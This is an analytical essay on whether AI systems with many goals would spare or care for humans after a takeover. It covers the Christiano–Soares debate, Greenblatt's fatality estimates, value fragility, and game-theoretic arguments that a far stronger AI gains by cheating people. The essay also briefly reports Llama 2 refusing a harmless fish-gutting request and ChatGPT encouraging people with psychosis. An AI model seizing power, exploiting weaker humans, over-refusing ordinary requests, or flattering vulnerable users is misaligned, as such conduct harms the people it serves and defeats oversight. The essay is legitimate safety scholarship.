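The commenter who proposed a thousand alien goals assumed that none of them would be about people. DragonGod doubted this, and thought that an agent with many objectives would probably care about humans, or about other agents in general. Turner agreed that such agents would be much safer. He thought it would be much easier to get part of an AI's motivation exactly right than to get all of it right. He also thought that, other things being equal, having more interests involved in the bargaining makes it more likely that some of them match ours.

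Turner's argument is reassuring only if at least one of the AI's goals is about people and is strong enough to affect how the AI uses its resources. The AI must also care about people in a way that protects them, since a farmer can care about cattle and still send them to slaughter.

### The chance that some goal is about people

Suppose an AI has *n* goals, and each has the same independent chance *p* of being about people's welfare. The chance that at least one of them is about people is

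1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance for each goal | Chance that at least one of 1,000 goals is about people |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |

Having a thousand goals therefore makes an agent much more likely to care about humans if goals that involve caring about them are fairly common among those that training might produce, but hardly more likely if such goals are very rare. Nobody has measured how common they are. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument with a far larger number. He reasons that if a mind's preferences have a great many loosely connected parts, at least a trillionth of them are more likely to be kind.

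The formula assumes that the goals are independent, but goals from the same training process probably aren't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the training method encourages concern for people, in which case each goal has a 1-in-100 chance of being about them. Otherwise the method never produces such a goal. The average chance per goal is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of getting at least one such goal falls from 63% to 10%, because all thousand goals now depend on whether the method encourages concern for people.

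Training on human text probably raises the chance that any given goal concerns humans, since language models read about people and their wishes far more often than about granite spheres. Under the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an AI will often come across the idea of free people getting what they want. But they doubt that it will adopt preferences from whatever it reads about, which they suspect is a human quirk that comes from peer pressure and a tribal past. Christiano's case also relies on how models are trained and used. Developers train models to imitate humans, who are sometimes kind, and users expect the models to seem kind too. Treating people well is also a good strategy for a model in training.

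The same familiarity could produce harmful goals. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considers AI systems that come to prefer that people be in certain states, because humans were so prominent in their training. Such a system might alter people without their consent. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely. He estimates that if AI takes over, all active motives to harm people combined, including some more exotic ones, have about an 8% chance of causing a large number of deaths.

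Some experimental evidence suggests that a model's good and bad traits come in groups. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write flawed code, and the models also began to declare themselves Nazis and misbehave in other ways. In their answer to *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this mildly good news, because training a model to behave well in one respect may improve it in many others. The correlation also means that a thousand goals may be closer to a few independent draws than to a thousand, and those draws could turn out well or badly.

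Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the result would help with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Whatever a model has learned to treat as goodness probably differs from actual goodness. For example, Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that this was unethical. A model can also have a concept of goodness without acting on it. They note that ChatGPT eggs on people suffering from psychosis even though it says this should not be done.

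One in a million is almost certainly too low for AI systems that developers train to help people. The harder questions are how much an AI with other goals would devote to helping people, and whether people would like the result.

### What 1% of the weight would secure

Suppose an AI controls a fixed stock of resources and has two goals. It gives a weight of 0.01 to providing for humans and 0.99 to making granite spheres. If it spends a share *h* of its resources on humans and the rest on spheres, it chooses *h* to maximise

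0.01·u(h) + 0.99·u(1 − h)

where *u* is the utility that either goal gets from its share.

If utility is linear, this comes to 0.99 − 0.98h, which falls as *h* rises, so the AI spends nothing on humans. If each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before, the AI should shift resources towards humans until moving a little more would make no difference to the total. At that point

0.01·u′(h) = 0.99·u′(1 − h)

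where u′ is the extra utility per extra unit of resources. For square-root utility, u′(h) is 1/(2√h), so the equation becomes √(1 − h)/√h = 99. Squaring both sides gives (1 − h)/h = 9,801, so *h* is 1/9,802. For logarithmic utility, u′(h) is 1/h, which gives (1 − h)/h = 99, so *h* is 1/100.

| Utility of a share *x* | Share for humans |
| --- | --- |
| *x* | nothing |
| √*x* | about 0.01% |
| log *x* | 1% |

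Logarithmic utility falls without limit as a goal's share approaches zero, so the AI never neglects a goal completely. Small changes in the shape of the utility function greatly affect how much humans get. If utility is *x* to the power 0.9, which is only slightly curved, their share is about one part in 10²⁰.

Having many goals can also help humans, which the bargaining-table argument leaves out. With square-root utility, each goal's share of resources is proportional to the square of its weight. If an AI puts 1% of the weight on humans and 99% on one other goal, humans get 0.01% of resources. If it divides that 99% equally among 99 goals, humans get 1%. An AI with linear utility and the same hundred goals would give everything to whichever goal was slightly easier to satisfy.

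One of Greenblatt's readers raised the linear case as an objection, accusing him of confusing a slight preference with a small share of the budget. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit money on apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to accept small losses in the decisions that the AI actually faces.

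The calculation also assumes that more resources always serve the human goal better. But keeping the existing population alive takes a fixed amount of resources. Suppose sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and the AI's utility is 0.99 times the share it spends on spheres, plus 0.01 if people survive. Sparing them loses the AI less than a billionth of a unit of utility and gains it a hundredth, so even this linear AI spares them, though it gives them nothing more.

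### The price of keeping people alive

An AI with no goal about people wouldn't give up even that billionth. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people would freeze if such an AI built a shell around the sun to collect its energy, even if it had no use for their bodies as fuel. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, since a species that has built one superintelligence might build another. People might be useful to it for a time, as horses were to us, but the horses still around after the car replaced them are there because some people like horses.

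Christiano accepts that real indifference would be deadly, but thinks sparing people would take so few resources that almost any concern for them would be enough. In a comment on Soares's essay, he guesses that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping Earth habitable would set the AI back mainly by delaying its expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's own resources comes to about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on the environment, on strangers and on respecting gods they don't believe in.

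Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed with Christiano and responded to the point about a second superintelligence. He argued that an AI civilisation wouldn't need to kill anyone to be safe, because it could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and the resources required wouldn't be large compared with those needed to feed that human.

Greenblatt's notes give estimates for this. He assumes that misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that badly violate their developers' intentions, have already taken over. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. This includes motives other than kindness. Aliens might pay the AI to spare people, or the AI might make a kind of bargain with distant beings whose choices it can predict but whom it never meets. He then allows about a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough,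 which leaves roughly 70%.

A slight motive to protect people could fail for several reasons. The AI might be so impatient that it would not accept even a month's delay. Several AI systems might be racing to expand, and any that stopped to protect people would lose ground. Or the AI might never act on the motive, as human organisations often neglect very small priorities. A slight motive also gives little protection during a takeover, when killing people might improve the AI's chance of winning.

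Taking these dangers together, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he had first put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people at 50%, then revised it to around 20%. The estimates of the resources needed to spare people give good reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain. The estimates of whether an AI would want to spare them are much less well supported, and one reader of the notes put the chance that it would do so because of preferences from its training at about 1%.

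### Is value fragile?

Wei Dai had two worries about DragonGod's claim, so he didn't see agents with many objectives as much safer by default or much easier to align. The first was that if only a few of an AI's many goals reflect human values, those values may get a small share of the universe, and most of the future's potential value would then be lost. The second was that a goal about humans might have to be right in every detail to prevent other disasters, such as a dystopia. If several goals were about humans, they might all have to be right.

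The second worry goes back to Yudkowsky's 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", which argues that human value has several dimensions and that losing just one can make the future worthless. An AI with every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. An AI that didn't value contact with reality might put everyone in machines that generate pleasant illusions, and one that didn't value consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

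Joe Carlsmith examines the essay in *An even deeper atheism*. The closest thing he has found to a formal argument for the essay's claim is *extremal Goodhart*, the idea that two measures can agree over an ordinary range of options but diverge at the extremes. For example, people in a cold house want it warmer. A controller that simply maximises temperature will please them if the heater can't go above 20 degrees, but will kill them if it can reach 500. A superintelligence can search a far wider range of options than anyone has considered, so slightly wrong values might lead it to an outcome that people find worthless.

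Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that an AI's values must be exactly right. To show that, someone would have to explain when and why the two measures diverge. He says the argument also applies to humans. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating a perfect experience for ever, or with living in an experience machine. Classical utilitarians would fill the universe with pleasure, while negative utilitarians, who aim only to reduce suffering, might prefer it empty. If small differences in values are fatal, most people should fear a future controlled by any other person almost as much as one controlled by a sphere-maker. People might agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended.

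Grace doubts that training causes the kind of error in Yudkowsky's examples. A child drawing a face from memory might ruin it by leaving out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave it out. Similarly, someone writing out a list of human values by hand might forget boredom. A system that learned values from large amounts of data would more likely get them all slightly wrong, and Grace can't think of a slight error like that which would be catastrophic. She adds that human values already cover a region, not a single point, so an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than some other human in charge.

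The comparison with faces works best for an AI that imitates, as a model does when it generates a typical face. An AI that instead searches every possible image for the one a face detector scores highest might find an image that doesn't look like a face at all. Whether a small error in an AI's values is fatal therefore depends on how the AI uses those values as well as on how accurate they are.

Turner drew a similar distinction when he asked Wei Dai what "exactly the right way" meant. It could mean that the AI's values must withstand an extreme search, so that even the plan it rates highest of all possible plans is good for people. Turner thinks this is hopeless, unnecessary, and not how realistic agents work. A mother who loves her son doesn't compare every possible plan by how happy he would look, so she never considers the one that fixes a smile on his face with surgery. Her love only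 has to influence which plans she thinks of and which she prefers. The phrase could also mean that the outcome depends on many details of how the AI's concern for people affects its decisions. Turner finds this plausible and says getting those details right might be very hard.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that alien motives would be a problem in an AI that planned far ahead and optimised the world extremely hard, but he thinks people don't need to build one. He is less worried about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. He considers these systems the most direct responsibility of today's researchers.

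Wei Dai asked what would happen once an AI made of shards had reflected and settled on a stable way of making decisions. If one shard had learned a distorted version of human values, what would correct it by then? And if the AI never maximised anything, how would people avoid losing most of the universe to shards with other interests? He suspected that new proposals often look safer than old ones only because nobody has worked out the details or tried to break them. Turner thought these were great points. Turner's distinction is a good answer to the claim that an AI's values must be perfect from the start, but it doesn't settle whether the AI's concern for people would survive reflection, which was also the issue in his dispute with Soares about diamonds.

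Carlsmith has also pointed out that an AI's values may be as fragile as ours. If slightly different values make a future worthless, an AI might see nothing to like in a future that humans control, and so have more reason to seize power. An AI with many kinds of goals, including short-term ones and rules of conduct, might be fairly content in a human-run world. Having many goals could therefore protect people by making takeover less attractive to the AI, even if none of those goals were about people.

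### Christiano and Soares on slight kindness

Christiano and Soares had the fullest debate about whether an AI would care slightly about humans. Christiano defines "kindness" as caring about whatever weak agents exist and helping them get what they want. He asks whether an AI would have a trillionth of this kindness, and he read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that it wouldn't. He guesses that humans would collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources to protecting weak agents, though only a fraction of this goes to cows. He finds it odd to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind, since humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

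He answered several objections:

- Nobody knows how to align AI. But evolution wasn't trying to make humans kind, and some kindness appeared anyway.
- Humans may be treating their own peculiarity as if it were universal. That would be a fair complaint if people had noticed that they like art and concluded that AI would too. But any species that builds AI will wonder whether it will be kind, so humans didn't choose the question to suit themselves.
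- Kindness is a side effect of caring for relatives. AI will have side effects of its own, including those of being selected to do things that people like.

Yudkowsky has listed about ten features of human history that encouraged kindness, such as the need to trade favours, living among allies, and using empathy to predict others. He concludes that training is very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano instead argues that if ten unrelated things each made humans somewhat kinder, kindness has many possible causes, and other minds will probably have some of them. He could accept a probability of around 50% that AI is kind, or somewhat lower, but not one near zero.

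Soares preferred the word "pseudokindness", because he thought "kindness" had too many other connotations. His main objection was that there are many ways to care about what weak agents want, and people would welcome few of them. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, for example, and only the most careful people would survive the results. It is also unclear what it would mean to satisfy a baby's preferences, or whether the AI should let the baby grow up. Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if people met a young alien species, they would try to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply fulfil its desires.

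Yudkowsky and Soares develop this objection on their book's website. An AI's preferences affect each other, so a small one is unlikely to survive unchanged. People who want to preserve nature might still, given the power, remove the mosquitoes that kill children. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them first. Even an unedited wish to let free people have what they want has many interpretations. The AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. They argue that putting some human values into an AI is different from putting all of them in at a low weight, which is what the calculation with 1% of the weight assumed.

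Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes checking with the people you are trying to help. If they hate what you propose, you try something else. Soares answered that the people being helped might have inconsistent preferences and approve of each step on a path whose end they would have rejected at the start. Christiano thought a helper could still avoid any outcome they considered as bad as death, without a theory of what they would want if they were wiser. Soares still worried about people gaining power before wisdom, like teenagers who gain enough power to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. Someone else suggested that a helper afraid of harming an alien species could just leave it alone.

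The conversation moved Soares towards thinking that an AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them, with a probability of at least one in a thousand. Christiano, in turn, found one argument against his own view compelling: humans acquired their kindness while they were not very intelligent, and evolution has had little time to remove it since, whereas an AI's training continues as it becomes more intelligent. He doubted that this difference would matter unless kindness were a disadvantage in training, but agreed that long enough training on tasks where kindness was a serious liability would eliminate it.

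Christiano is more persuasive about what kindness normally involves, since an AI that takes instructions from people all day will have had a lot of practice asking what they want. Soares is more persuasive about reflection. Another participant worried that an AI might eventually see no reason to favour existing people over minds it could create, and might prefer beings it considered an improvement. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* hoped instead that AI systems with messy values learned partly from human culture would respect the boundaries of any existing being. Nobody in the discussion had evidence that would decide between these views.

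### Survival, a good life and control of the future

Much of the disagreement is about which loss matters. Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and that it would probably be a serious and irreversible mistake even if everyone survived. Soares cares most about what becomes of the universe, so he hasn't thought much about whether a few humans would live on in something like a zoo. Shulman objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that telling them death is almost certain would be misleading if it isn't, just as it would be misleading for climate activists to claim that missing the next emissions target will kill everyone. Soares replied that his essay was only about what a completely indifferent AI would do.

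A reader of Greenblatt's notes described an AI that would save lives and do nothing else for people. It loses 1 unit of utility for every person it kills, gains 1,000 from each star it uses itself, and gains 10 from each star it gives to humans. Killing all 8 billion people would reduce its utility as much as losing 8 million stars, so it would accept a considerable delay to keep them alive. It would never give them a star, because it gains more from using each one itself.

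| What the AI wants for people | Do they survive? | Do they live well? | Do they control the future? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No, once it expands | No | No |
| Not to kill them | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| To grant every wish, within a budget | Until someone wishes otherwise | Only if they wish carefully | No |
| To improve them | Perhaps not as themselves | By the AI's standards | No |
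| To help them live as they choose, using a billionth of its resources | Probably | Probably | Only within their share |

People could survive and still live in grim conditions. Greenblatt expects preserving Earth to take more resources than preserving its inhabitants, so an AI with a slight motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and move people into a shelter. In the bottom row of the table, people might have long and happy lives, which is most of what many of them want. Yudkowsky and Soares would still consider it a tragedy on a cosmic scale if humanity were confined to a billionth of the universe.

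### Would cooperation produce morality?

DragonGod's other reason for optimism was that AI systems might develop some form of morality because cooperation is the best strategy in game theory. A critic replied that this is false unless something like laws or contracts can enforce the cooperation. Without enforcement, the situation is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does. Suppose an AI and humanity can trade honestly or cheat, with these gains:

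| | People trade honestly | People cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI trades honestly | AI 3, people 3 | AI 0, people 5 |
| AI cheats | AI 5, people 0 | AI 1, people 1 |

If they meet only once, the AI gains by cheating. But the critic's claim is too strong for parties that expect to meet again. Suppose people trade honestly until the AI cheats, then cheat in every later round. If the AI values each round δ times as much as the one before, honest trade is worth 3/(1 − δ) to it, and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good whenever δ is at least 1/2. When δ is 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. Each side can punish the other by ending the trade, so neither needs a court.

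That threat stops working when one side is far stronger. If the AI can take 5 in every round and people can't prevent it, cheating is worth 5/(1 − δ), which is more than honest trade however patient the AI is. When δ is 0.9, cheating is worth 50 and honest trade is worth 30. If the AI isn't sure that it can overpower people, and would get nothing if it tried and failed, it does better to trade as long as its chance of success is below 60%. That uncertainty might protect people for a long time if AI becomes powerful gradually.

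People must also have something to trade. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to be able to rearrange a human's atoms into a better trading partner. Competition among several AI systems would not necessarily help either. The systems might have good reason to keep agreements with each other but no reason to include people in them. One commenter compared them to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while they conquered everyone else.

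An agent can cooperate out of self-interest without being moral. A shopkeeper who is honest only because customers can go elsewhere may start to cheat them once the other shops close. For cooperation to protect people from a much stronger AI, the AI would have to keep cooperating after its original reason for doing so had gone. Humans seem to have done something like this, since many are kind to strangers and animals that can never return the favour. If treating people well benefits an AI throughout its training, the AI might likewise come to value it. This is the best version of DragonGod's argument, but it depends on which behaviours training turns into values, not on game theory.

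The critic gave the example of animals, which can't enforce anything and which people mostly exploit. Pets, the main exception, often live well, but their owners decide where they live, what they eat and whether they breed. The critic later decided that cooperation with AI doesn't need enforcement after all. Developers can reward an AI directly for good behaviour and adjust the network that produces it, which nobody can do to another person. The critic still expected that the imbalance of power under aligned AI would cause democracy to decay and give way over the centuries to benevolent totalitarianism.
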